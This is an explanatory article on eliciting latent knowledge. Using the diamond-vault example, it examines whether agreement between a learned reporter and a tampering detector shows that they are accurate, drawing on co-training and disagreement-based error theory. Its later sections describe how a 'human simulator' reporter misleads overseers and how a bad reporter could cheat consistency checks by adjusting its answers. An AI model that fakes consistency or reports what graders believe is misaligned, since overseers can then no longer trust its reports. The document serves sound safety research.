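# Enforcing consistency between two learned AI components that report on the same input

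## The two components and what it means for them to be consistent

Some machine-learning systems contain two trained components that read the same input and each output a claim about it. If the two claims cannot both be true, an observer can tell that at least one component is wrong without knowing the correct answer. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several methods that use this fact. Some train the components to give compatible outputs, some raise an alarm when the outputs conflict, and some have the components exchange predictions until they settle. All are meant for questions where nobody has a trustworthy answer to check against. Compatible outputs can still both be wrong, so it is not obvious how much these methods can establish.

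*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example, an imagined vault that protects a diamond, with an AI system controlling its sensors and machinery. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. With some action sequences, the diamond is gone but the footage still looks good, because a screen hangs in front of the camera or a replica sits on the pedestal. To predict the footage correctly in the screen case, the predictor had to compute that the screen would go up, so its internal state should contain some trace of the screen. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting such traces eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

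Two further components can try to recover them. A *reporter* is a learned component that answers questions about the input, usually in words. In the vault example, the question is "Is the diamond there?" Christiano and colleagues attach the reporter to the predictor as a second output branch, so that it shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. A *detector* is a learned component that outputs a score or flag for one property of the input, in this case tampering. Many detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that developers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output).

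Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a small working version of the vault example. The vault is a list in a short Python program, the robber and the protector are pieces of code that act on it, and three print statements stand in for the cameras by testing for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. A small language model learned to predict what the statements would print. Roger and colleagues then tried to detect tampering without using any labels for the difficult programs. They had 5,000 trusted programs, simple enough to rule out tampering, and 20,000 difficult, untrusted ones. In 15 percent of the untrusted programs the three measurements contradicted one another, a sign that something like tampering had happened and only partly worked. They trained a probe to tell these programs from the trusted ones, and tested it on programs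 where all three measurements indicate a diamond that may or may not be there. The probe clearly beat simple baselines. On another of their datasets, where the task was to tell whether code is correct or merely passes its tests, the simple baselines did better than the probe.

A detector does not need to see examples of tampering. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that also published the vault example, proposed such a detector in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The method starts with footage in which the diamond appears because it is there, and finds the mechanism inside the predictor that produces this appearance. The detector would then flag any later input on which a different mechanism produces it. The center acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so the detector was only a proposal at that stage.

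### Which outputs exclude each other

A *consistency relation* specifies which pairs of outputs from the two components can be true together. The components are in *agreement* when their outputs satisfy this relation, even if one or both outputs are wrong.

The rule depends on what a flag means. Suppose the cameras show a diamond. If a flag means only that someone interfered with the picture, then a flag and the answer "yes" can both be true, since a thief may hack the camera and then fail to open the case. Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering more narrowly, as interference that makes an outcome look good when it is not. Under their definition, a flag on a picture of a diamond implies that the diamond is gone, which contradicts the answer "yes". The definition matters for the Python vault, where half of the generated data consisted of programs in which the diamond was there but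 at least one measurement would have come out positive without it. Roger and colleagues left those programs out of the scoring set.

With the narrow definition, and the cameras showing a diamond, there are four possible pairs:

| Detector | Reporter | Relation | If the diamond is there | If the diamond is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no flag | "yes" | agreement | both right | both wrong |
| flag | "no" | agreement | both wrong | both right |
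| no flag | "no" | disagreement | only the reporter is wrong | only the detector is wrong |
| flag | "yes" | disagreement | only the detector is wrong | only the reporter is wrong |

A consistency check registers agreement or disagreement and nothing else. An ordinary quiet night and a perfect theft can both produce "no flag" and "yes". Disagreement carries more information, since it proves that one of the components is wrong, though it does not identify which. (With a question like "where is the diamond?", two wrong answers can also differ from each other, so the general guarantee is that at least one is wrong.)

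*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives this a general form. It uses a condition P on a set of inputs and a condition Q on answers, such that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of their true answers. If P holds and a model's answers violate Q, at least one of those answers is wrong. The paper's own tests give several related inputs to a single model. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup has to give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. In the vault, P is that both components read the same night's data, and Q is that exactly one of "tampering" and "the diamond is there" holds.

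### Why anyone wants a second component

The second component would add little if someone could open the vault and look every night. Christiano and colleagues assume that people can label the nights on which a weak AI runs the vault, because its attempts at tampering are obvious. People can no longer label the nights once a stronger AI carries out plans too complicated for them to follow. More cameras would help for a while, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them. Comparing two components needs no labels, so developers can do it on as many unlabelled nights as they like.

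Comparisons of this kind find errors even in very strong systems. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, along with rotated and mirrored copies. Under the rules of chess, each copy has exactly the same value as its original. On 0.6 percent of the positions, the engine's evaluations differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Even a beginner can see that at least one of two such evaluations is wrong, without knowing the correct value.

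Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, stated that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have perfect scores, but if they agree on everything, any score from zero to perfect is possible. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, had already used this logic to build an alarm for questions with two possible answers. The alarm uses only unlabelled data to prove that at least one classifier in a group is malfunctioning.

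The later paper extends the alarm to more answers by counting how often each expert gives each one. In its example, two judges compare 25 pairs of chatbot answers, and for each pair they name the better answer or declare a tie. One judge is a pooled vote of the people who made the dataset, and the other is OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 declared three ties, so it cannot have got more than three ties right. Applying constraints like this one to every possible answer key shows that the judges cannot both exceed about 46 percent accuracy on all three verdicts. An operator who requires 50 percent can therefore sound an alarm without an answer key. Measured against human experts, GPT-4 got only about 14 percent of the ties right, but the alarm could not show that its accuracy was that low or that it was the weaker judge.

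### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious alternative, training one reporter on the nights people can label, may not produce a reporter that stays accurate on the other nights. Christiano and colleagues explain why by describing two reporters that would do equally well in such training.

A *direct translator* states what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into the human notion of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". It can still be wrong if the predictor is wrong. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and footage from the predictor's computation and states what a human would believe after looking at them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrast the two on a pair of cases with identical footage, one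 with the diamond safe and one with the diamond stolen behind a hacked camera. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers "yes" in both cases, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

Training on human labels does not distinguish between the two reporters. On nights that people understand, what they believe is also what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people make occasional mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also applies the distinction to language models, where the simulator reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

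In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this worry. They generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its grader would believe. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, and the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. Then the method may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. If the grader does make mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, then every fully capable agent is the simulator. The first result does not give a probability that training will produce the simulator. It also does not rule out training that prefers some agents to others on grounds other than their answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback from interpretability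 methods, which examine a model's internals.

That is roughly the argument for pairing a reporter with a probe. On a night of tampering that no person could notice, a human simulator answers "yes" and a working detector flags the tampering, so the two disagree. But the detector has to work on such nights, and if people train it on nights they can label, the earlier ambiguity returns. It may learn to flag all tampering, or only tampering that a person would notice. In the second case, both components miss a theft that no person could notice, and so they agree.

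### Training term, alarm, exchange

Developers can apply the consistency relation while they train the components, by adding a term to the training loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible):

total loss = error on labelled nights + λ × disagreement on all nights

The number λ sets the weight given to disagreement. Fluri and colleagues note that many learning methods already enforce consistency during training, typically where labels are expensive rather than unobtainable. A developer with expensive labels can buy a few and check whether the extra term helped, but nobody can do this in the vault example. The term shrinks whether the reporter learns to follow a good detector or the detector learns to stay silent whenever the reporter answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues also suspect that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent without being honest.

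The relation can also be used as an alarm at run time, without changing the components. If they conflict, the system blocks the planned action or asks a person to intervene. The alarm does not identify which component is wrong, so someone has to decide what to do next, and false alarms waste time. Its advantage is that the components have not been trained to avoid triggering it.

The components can also exchange predictions before either answer is final. In an *agreement protocol*, two predictors take turns stating and revising their predictions until they are close. The reporter might start with a 90 percent probability that the diamond is there, then lower it to 60 percent after the detector reports a 70 percent probability of tampering. The detector then revises its own prediction. This can pool information that each component had separately, but the final predictions are no longer independent,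 so comparing them no longer works as a check.

### Calibration and shared errors

Comparing probabilities takes more care than comparing a flag with a "yes". When the cameras show a diamond, the probability of tampering and the probability that the diamond is there should add up to one, but requiring this makes sense only if both components are well *calibrated*. A component is well calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p. For example, if a calibrated detector gives a 30 percent probability of tampering on each of 100 nights, about 30 of those nights involve tampering.

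A calibrated component can still be useless. If thieves tamper on one night in ten, a detector that outputs 10 percent every night is perfectly calibrated, but its output is the same whether or not they tamper. Two calibrated components can also give different probabilities for the same night, since one may extract more information from the input, so a gap between probabilities is weaker evidence of error than a flat contradiction. A detector can be useful without being calibrated, too. Roger and colleagues scored their detectors by how often a random case with a real diamond ranks above a random case with a faked one. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, and none of their probing techniques gave a calibrated probe. Turning such a probe's scores into flags requires choosing a threshold, which partly determines how many disagreements appear.

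*Error correlation* is how much more often two components err on the same inputs than they would if their errors were independent. Say the detector and the reporter are each wrong on 100 nights out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, they are wrong together on about 10 nights and disagree on about 180. If 50 of the errors coincide, they disagree on 100 nights. If all the errors coincide, they are wrong together on 100 nights and never disagree. As more errors coincide, the alarm rings less often and more errors go undetected. A year without an alarm could therefore mean that both components are excellent or that they have identical faults. Identical faults are a real possibility when both components learned from the same data or read the activations of the same predictor.

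## Statistical theory: when agreement is evidence of accuracy

The earlier example, with a detector and a reporter that are each wrong on 10 percent of nights, extends to other degrees of error correlation. Let r be the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when all the errors coincide. On a random night, both are wrong with probability

0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r

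Each component is wrong alone with probability 0.09(1 − r), so they disagree with probability 0.18(1 − r). They are both right with probability 0.81 + 0.09r. Three values of r give the following figures:

| r | Both wrong | Disagreement | Accuracy when they agree | Share of one component's errors that cause a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | about 94.0% | 45% |
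| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

If both components are 90 percent accurate and their errors are independent, flagging disagreements catches nine in ten of the reporter's errors. When the components agree, the chance that the reporter is wrong falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. However, the check flags 18 percent of inputs, and the reporter is right on half of those. If the correlation between errors is r = 0.5, the check misses more than half of the reporter's errors, although the reporter's 94 percent accuracy when the components agree may still look reassuring. At r = 1, the reporter is 90 percent accurate when the components agree, the same as without the check.

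An operator without labels cannot tell which row applies. A disagreement rate of 9 percent fits the middle row, but it also fits two components that each err independently on only 4.7 percent of nights. Estimating an error rate from a disagreement rate requires an assumption about how the two components' errors are related.

The usual assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that, given the true answer, one component's output gives no further information about the other's. Errors can be correlated (r > 0) even when this assumption holds. Suppose thieves come on 20 percent of nights, and each component misses half of the thefts, independently of the other, and makes no other mistakes. Each is wrong on 10 percent of nights and both are wrong on 5 percent, so r is about 0.44, because all the errors fall on theft nights. Conditional independence would fail if some kind of theft were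 harder than the rest for both components to detect.

### Two learners that label data for each other

Conditional independence entered this literature through *co-training*, a method for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted a program that could pick out course home pages among the web pages of computer science departments. Each page comes with two descriptions, or views. One is the text on the page, and the other is the text of the links that point to it. Either view should be enough to classify the page, given enough labels. Blum and Mitchell started with only 12 labelled pages, 3 of them course pages, and ran this procedure:

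1. Train one classifier on the page text and another on the link text, using only the labelled pages.
2. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages. From this pool, each classifier selects the one page that it most confidently labels a course page and the three that it most confidently labels as something else.
3. Add these pages to the labelled set, with the labels that the classifiers gave them.
4. Refill the pool and start again, for 30 rounds.

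Over five random splits of 1,051 pages, co-training cut the error rate of the page-text classifier from 12.9 to 6.2 percent. The link-text classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4 to 11.6 percent, perhaps because links contain few words. Multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities gave an error rate of 5.0 percent, compared with 11.1 percent without the unlabelled pages. These results come from one small dataset, and Blum and Mitchell asked for further experiments. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) describes a variant in which an example enters the labelled set only if both models agree on it, so agreement takes the place of a human label.

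Blum and Mitchell also proved that under conditional independence, co-training can turn a weak classifier into an arbitrarily accurate one using unlabelled data alone, provided the pattern to be learned is of a type that an algorithm can learn from randomly corrupted labels. The proof treats the first classifier's output as a noisy label for the second view. Under conditional independence, the chance that a label is wrong depends only on the page's true class, not on its text. The wrong labels therefore fall at random on the texts within each class, and the second learner can average them out. This works as long as the error rate on true course pages and the error rate on other pages sum to less than one, which holds for any classifier that does slightly better than chance.

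When both learners see the same input, the wrong labels are no longer random. Suppose the detector misses every theft where the thief leaves a replica on the pedestal. If its outputs serve as labels for the reporter, the reporter is wrongly given the label "safe" on exactly those nights. It can learn that pattern as easily as a real one, and training on more unlabelled nights will only reinforce it.

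Blum and Mitchell illustrate the same point without noise, using a graph. It has a dot for every page text and a dot for every link text, and a line connects two dots if they describe the same page. Two pages that share either text must have the same label, so all pages in a connected cluster must too. One human label can therefore label every page in a large cluster. But if each page's two texts are identical, every page is a separate pair of dots, and its label applies to no other page. Blum and Mitchell note that unlabelled data may be useless in that case.

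Blum and Mitchell also came to think their assumption was less plausible than it had first seemed, because it nearly determines the answer before anyone supplies a label. If the views are conditionally independent and every combination of views within a class can occur, only four labellings make the two views agree everywhere: the correct one, its exact reverse, "yes" for everything and "no" for everything. The constant labellings also matter for the vault, because a detector that never flags anything agrees perfectly with a reporter that always answers "yes".

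### From a disagreement rate to an error bound

Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that learning is possible, but it does not tell anyone how accurate a given pair of classifiers is. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, supplied a bound that depends only on quantities an observer can measure without labels. Take the nights on which the detector gives one particular output, and let d be the share of them on which the reporter contradicts it. (A component may also abstain, and d counts only the nights on which the reporter answers.) With a large enough sample, and d below one half for each of the detector's outputs, the reporter's error rate on the corresponding class of nights is at most

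d / (1 − 2d)

A disagreement rate of 5 percent gives a bound of about 5.6 percent, and 10 percent gives 12.5 percent. At one third, the bound reaches 100 percent and is useless. Smaller samples require a correction, which grows with the complexity of the two rules because more complex rules have more ways to agree by chance.

The vault example shows how the proof works. If the reporter answers "no" (the diamond is gone) on 95 percent of the nights when the detector flags tampering, some of those nights are thefts and others are false alarms. Under conditional independence, the reporter answers "no" at the same rate on flagged thefts as on all thefts, and at the same rate on false alarms as on all safe nights. To reach 95 percent overall, it must usually answer "no" on at least one of the two kinds of night. If it usually answers "yes" on unflagged nights, the same reasoning shows that it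 usually answers "yes" on at least one kind. It can't usually give both answers on the same kind, so it must usually answer "no" on one kind and "yes" on the other.

If "no" goes with thefts, the reporter usually answers "yes" on safe nights. Few of the flagged nights can therefore be safe, or there would be more "yes" answers among them. The share of thefts among flagged nights is at least 1 − 2d, which here is 90 percent. Whenever the reporter is wrong about one of these thefts, it contradicts the detector. By conditional independence, the reporter's error rate on flagged thefts equals its error rate e on all thefts. Hence 0.9 × e is at most 0.05, and e is at most 5.6 percent.

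That last use of the assumption fails when both components read the same footage. The thefts that the detector flags are then likely to be the obvious ones, on which the reporter also does well. The reporter's error rate on flagged thefts no longer equals its error rate on all thefts, and it may miss the same thefts the detector misses. In the extreme case, two identical copies of one component never disagree, so d is zero and the formula gives an error rate of zero, whatever the real error rate is.

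Dasgupta and colleagues explain the result by noting that if the two inputs share nothing except the true answer, any information the two outputs share must come from that answer, so outputs that agree a lot must reveal a lot about it. Two components that read the same footage share everything in it, and they might both respond to whether it would look good to a person. If their outputs are conditionally independent given how the footage looks, the theorem still applies, but with "looks good" in place of "the diamond is there". It then bounds their errors about how the vault looks, but not their errors about the diamond.

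Even where the assumption holds, the correct pair of rules and a pair with both answers reversed agree equally often, so a few labels are still needed to settle which answer means theft. The theorem does rule out a pair of rules that always give the same constant answer, because if the detector never flags anything, there are no flagged nights on which to measure d, and the theorem's condition fails. Dasgupta and colleagues wrote that conditional independence is "at best only approximately true in practice". They suggested allowing a small amount of extra shared information between the views and letting the error bound grow with it.

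### Weaker conditions on the two views

Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced conditional independence with a condition called expansion. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) gives it as a formula. Choose any set S₁ of inputs in the first view and any set S₂ in the second. For some fixed α above zero,

P(exactly one view is in its set) ≥ α × min[P(both are in their sets), P(neither is)]

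S₁ and S₂ can be read as the sets of examples on which each learner is already confident. The left side is then the share of examples on which only one learner is confident, and which it can therefore label for the other. Expansion guarantees that some such examples remain until the learners are confident on nearly all of them. The views may be correlated, but not so strongly that both learners are confident on exactly the same examples. Balcan, Blum and Yang proved that expansion is enough for co-training to succeed, though they needed stronger learners on each view than Blum and Mitchell did.

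Expansion does not hold for two components with the same input. If the views are identical, one can choose the same set for both. No example is then in exactly one of the sets, so the left side is zero while the right side is positive, and the condition fails for every α. In the vault, expansion would be more plausible if the detector read a weight sensor under the pedestal and the reporter read the cameras, because the sensor would easily detect many thefts that are hard to see. A thief who defeats both the sensor and the cameras on the same nights would still be a problem.

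Researchers have nonetheless had some success with methods that train two different learners on a single view. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* points out that the results on conditional independence and on expansion do not explain why such methods can work. Newer co-training theory still relies on assumptions about the views. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) claims that each round of exchanging labels cuts the expected error by a constant factor until it reaches a minimum, but only "under standard co-training assumptions".

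### Estimating accuracy from several classifiers

Instead of bounding errors with one disagreement rate, one can try to solve for them with several. Suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The other two pairs give two more equations of this form, which is enough to solve for the three error rates, provided the classifiers do better than chance. If each pair agrees on 82 percent of inputs, each classifier has an error rate of 10 percent. A detector and a reporter alone give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three components.

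The estimate also requires the classifiers' errors to be independent. If the three classifiers each have an error rate of 10 percent but every pair has an error correlation of 0.5, each pair agrees on 91 percent of inputs and the equations give an error rate of 4.7 percent. If all their errors coincide, the equations give an error rate of zero. Shared errors make the estimate too low, and the operator cannot detect this from the agreement rates.

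Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, used a related structure for any larger number of classifiers. If the classifiers are conditionally independent, the covariance between each pair of outputs is a product of two numbers, one for each classifier, so the full table of covariances determines those numbers. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) borrows a method that epidemiologists use to assess diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. The method compares populations in which the condition is more and less common. Two tests and two populations give six independent observed frequencies and six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the prevalence in each population. In principle, a detector and a reporter could therefore be enough if the operator had one set of nights with frequent tampering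 and another with little. The components would have to be conditionally independent and have the same error rates in both sets. The error rates might differ between the sets because burglars who come more often may also be more skilled.

Platanios and co-authors developed several accuracy estimators based on agreement rates. According to *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, one of the earlier ones assumes independent errors. A later version, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), added logical constraints between several classification problems, such as a rule that something can belong to only one of two categories. The method estimates each classifier's accuracy by treating agreement as a sign of accuracy and constraint violations as a sign of error, as a consistency check does. On four real datasets, the estimates came within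 a few percent of the true accuracy. This is good evidence that agreement is informative on ordinary data, but weaker evidence about the vault, where the worry is that agreement stops being informative on a class of inputs.

### Two training runs of one network

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two networks with the same architecture and training data disagree about as often as they are wrong, even though they have about as much shared origin as two components can have without being copies. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method for neural networks, involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed in only one of these choices and compared their outputs on test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of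 small images in ten categories, networks trained on 10,000 images with different initial weights had an average test error of 33.7 percent, and a pair of them disagreed on 30.7 percent of the test images. When the two networks had separate training data, the error was 34.1 percent and the disagreement rate was 35.4 percent.

This equality does not follow from the definitions. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of 34 percent could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 68 percent of inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal reported the equality for networks trained on separate data, and Jiang and colleagues later showed that it nearly holds for networks trained on the same data. The equality is useful because it lets anyone estimate a network's error rate by training it twice and counting disagreements on unlabelled data.

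For an alarm, the equality is less encouraging than it sounds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, derived an identity that, for yes-or-no answers from a classifier and a checker, comes to

accuracy of the classifier − agreement rate = error rate of the checker − 2 × rate at which both are wrong

The left side is zero exactly when half of the checker's errors coincide with the classifier's. For example, if two yes-or-no components each have an error rate of 10 percent and disagree on 10 percent of inputs, they are wrong together on 5 percent, which is an error correlation of about 0.44. The disagreement rate would then accurately estimate each component's error rate, but a disagreement alarm would miss half of each component's errors. The relation between disagreement and shared errors is looser with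 ten categories, because two wrong answers can differ.

Jiang and colleagues traced the equality to calibration. If a network is trained many times and the set of runs is calibrated, then among the inputs on which 80 percent of the runs answer "yes", the correct answer is "yes" for 80 percent. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A random run is wrong with probability 0.2 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0.8 when it is "no", so its average error rate on these inputs is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The same holds for every percentage, so the expected disagreement rate equals the expected error rate. If calibration is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most the calibration error, as Jiang and colleagues define it. The theorem applies to averages over many runs, and Jiang and colleagues could not fully explain why single pairs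 of runs also come so close to equality.

Calibration requires that if every training run outputs "safe" on some set of nights, all of those nights are safe. A theft that every run labels "safe" violates this requirement but produces no disagreement. So the condition that makes disagreement a good estimate of error rules out the case people want a detector and a reporter for.

It therefore matters whether calibration holds on new kinds of data. Jiang and colleagues tried networks on PACS, a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, training on one style and testing on the others. For networks that had already learned from a large image collection, the equality held approximately except from photos to cartoons, from photos to sketches and from sketches to photos. This may seem odd, because a common starting point should make the networks more alike. Jiang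 and colleagues called these observations preliminary and acknowledged that checking calibration requires labelled test data, which defeats the purpose.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, took this objection further. They showed that the expected disagreement rate equals the error rate that the ensemble (the set of runs taken together) predicts for itself. The theorem therefore establishes little more than that a calibrated ensemble predicts its own error rate correctly. They also found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on data like the training data, so one cannot assume that calibration measured on familiar inputs carries over to shifted ones. Disagreement may still rise on unfamiliar inputs and serve as a warning, but its size is no longer a reliable estimate of the error rate.

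### Agreement that ordinary training produces

Training can also push two models towards each other when nobody asks for agreement and the models never exchange predictions. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, proved this for several common methods, including neural networks, when two models train on independent samples from the same source. They consider models that output numbers, and define disagreement D as the average squared difference between the two outputs. The proof starts from an identity about the average of the two models, where MSE is the mean squared error:

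D = 2 × [MSE(first) + MSE(second) − 2 × MSE(average)]

According to this identity, two models disagree exactly to the extent that averaging them would reduce the error. If averaging hardly helps, they must already be close. Now take two networks with n internal units each. A network with 2n units can compute their average by running both side by side. So if the best network with 2n units is barely better than the best network with n units, averaging cannot help much. Written out, with ε for how far each trained network may fall short of the best one of its size,

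D ≤ 4 × (best error at size n − best error at size 2n + ε)

Error cannot fall below zero, so the gain from doubling network size must eventually become small, and so must disagreement. This may take enormous networks in the worst case, but Eaton and colleagues expect much faster progress in practice because error usually falls smoothly as networks grow. The ε also matters because the theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network of the given size, and nobody can generally verify this for a large network.

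The right side of the bound contains the difference between two errors, which can be small even when both errors are large. Suppose the components output probabilities, the best error at one network size is 0.200, and doubling the size lowers it to 0.199. If training finds the best network each time, D is at most 0.004, so the two outputs typically differ by no more than about 0.06. Yet an error of 0.2 is not much better than the 0.25 from always answering "50 percent". Eaton and colleagues give an extreme example with a method that combines k simple models, where nearly all models are useless and a very rare one is perfect. Until k is large enough that the perfect model is likely to turn up, adding more models does not help, and two independent runs will agree closely while both are almost entirely wrong.

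The theorem also measures error against the labels in the data. If the labels record what people believed about the vault, two reporters will agree more and more closely as they approach the best possible prediction of those beliefs, so both may be human simulators. Because D is an average over the kind of data the models trained on, the reporters can still differ greatly on rare nights when D is small, and a small D doesn't limit how much they differ on new kinds of nights.

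This differs from the finding that two runs disagree as often as they are wrong, partly because the two results count disagreement differently. Two networks that both output a 70 percent probability of "yes" have a D of zero. If each gives the likelier answer, both say "yes" and never disagree, although they are wrong on 30 percent of such inputs even when the probability is correct. The runs that Jiang and colleagues trained were still far from complete agreement, and varied enough at random to reveal many of their errors. Eaton and colleagues cite experiments in which larger models gave more consistent predictions across training runs. An alarm that compares two runs would then go off less often as models grow, even on questions where their accuracy has stopped improving.

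## The worst-case argument that consistency can be faked

The error bounds from statistics hold only if the two components' errors are related in a particular way, which an operator cannot check without labels. The Alignment Research Center had the stricter goal of finding a training method that produces a direct translator whatever the predictor has learned, so one conceivable failure was enough to reject a method. It considered several methods that rely on consistency and described a possible failure for each.

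### A builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people judge what they see. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do equally well in training. The builder can still argue that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that training would favour the good reporter. If that argument fails, the builder has to find a new strategy.

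The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that the answer is plainly wrong, and that the model "knows" it is wrong. The last condition is easiest to meet when the predictor correctly forecasts the effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event happened. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they argue that they don't need to as long as the failures are this blatant.

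In the usual test case, the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on others. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage and a model of human reasoning, so the work it has to do depends on the size of the human's net. A direct translator has to convert the predictor's variables into human concepts, which may take more work as the predictor's net grows. The breaker can therefore imagine a predictor so large that imitating a human takes less work than translating. A training method that favours simple or fast reporters would then favour the human simulator.

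Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets in their argument, although real networks are much messier. They reply that a real predictor might still do some of its reasoning this way, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy networks but fail on a tidy one. They focus on the worst case because they fear that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. Worst-case analysis is also quick, since they can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

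### Penalising answers that do not fit together

A human simulator considers each night separately, so its answers for different nights need not be consistent. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered running the reporter on many inputs and penalising suspicious patterns in its answers. For example, two nights might have almost the same actions and footage, but with tampering visible on only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only on that night may be a human simulator.

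In the contest whose results the Alignment Research Center reviewed, Sam Marks proposed a related test, in which training would penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. In his example, a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, but the human simulator's answer switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". The center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but can make it describe a very different world, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

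Christiano and colleagues also worked out a subtler check. A robber will take the diamond unless the AI that runs the vault stops him. People think the AI has a 1 percent chance of stopping him and, independently, a 1 percent chance of tampering with the cameras so that nothing looks wrong. On some nights, the AI repeatedly reads one location in memory. People can see this but do not know that it helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor takes this into account and gives tampering a 49 percent probability on those nights. It therefore gives safe-looking footage a probability of about 50 percent, while people would give it about 2 percent.

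On these nights, the direct translator reports tampering 49 percent of the time and a successful defence 1 percent of the time, with no correlation between the two. The human simulator reports how a person would explain the safe-looking footage. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and either one is enough to explain the footage. The simulator therefore reports each on about 25 percent of the nights, and hardly ever reports both. If the two were independent, it would report both on about 6 percent. This negative correlation comes from explaining the footage with a mistaken model of the world, so training could penalise it.

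To avoid the penalty, a bad reporter would have to take account of its answers on other nights. If the training process picks the nights at random, there are exponentially many combinations to prepare for. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a setting in complexity theory where a verifier with little computing power questions much more powerful "provers". A single prover can work out the most convincing answer, but two provers that cannot communicate have to keep their answers consistent without knowing what the other was asked. In general, they cannot do this even with exponential computing time. Honest provers do not have this problem, so under strict enough checks, honesty might also be the strategy that requires the least computation for a reporter.

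A detector and a reporter are also two separate components, but if both imitate human judgement, they agree without communicating. Comparing them on single nights would then never expose the imitation. Only checks across nights, like the one with the strange correlation, might expose it.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a bad reporter could learn to pass any check that people can apply. They suspect that some false set of answers will always pass, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, and usually it is not. Several coherent stories can fit the same evidence, and people choose between them partly by assuming, for example, that simple rules that worked in the past will keep working. This is a good reason to think that false but consistent answers exist, but a weaker reason to think that training would find them, because that depends on how much computation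 the answers require.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how a reporter could cheat on the correlation check. It starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for sets of facts where those answers would show a telltale correlation, and adjusts them to push the correlation the other way. It has to do this without changing the predicted observations. The result could look even more consistent than the direct translator's answers, and they did not know whether that would defeat consistency checks in general.

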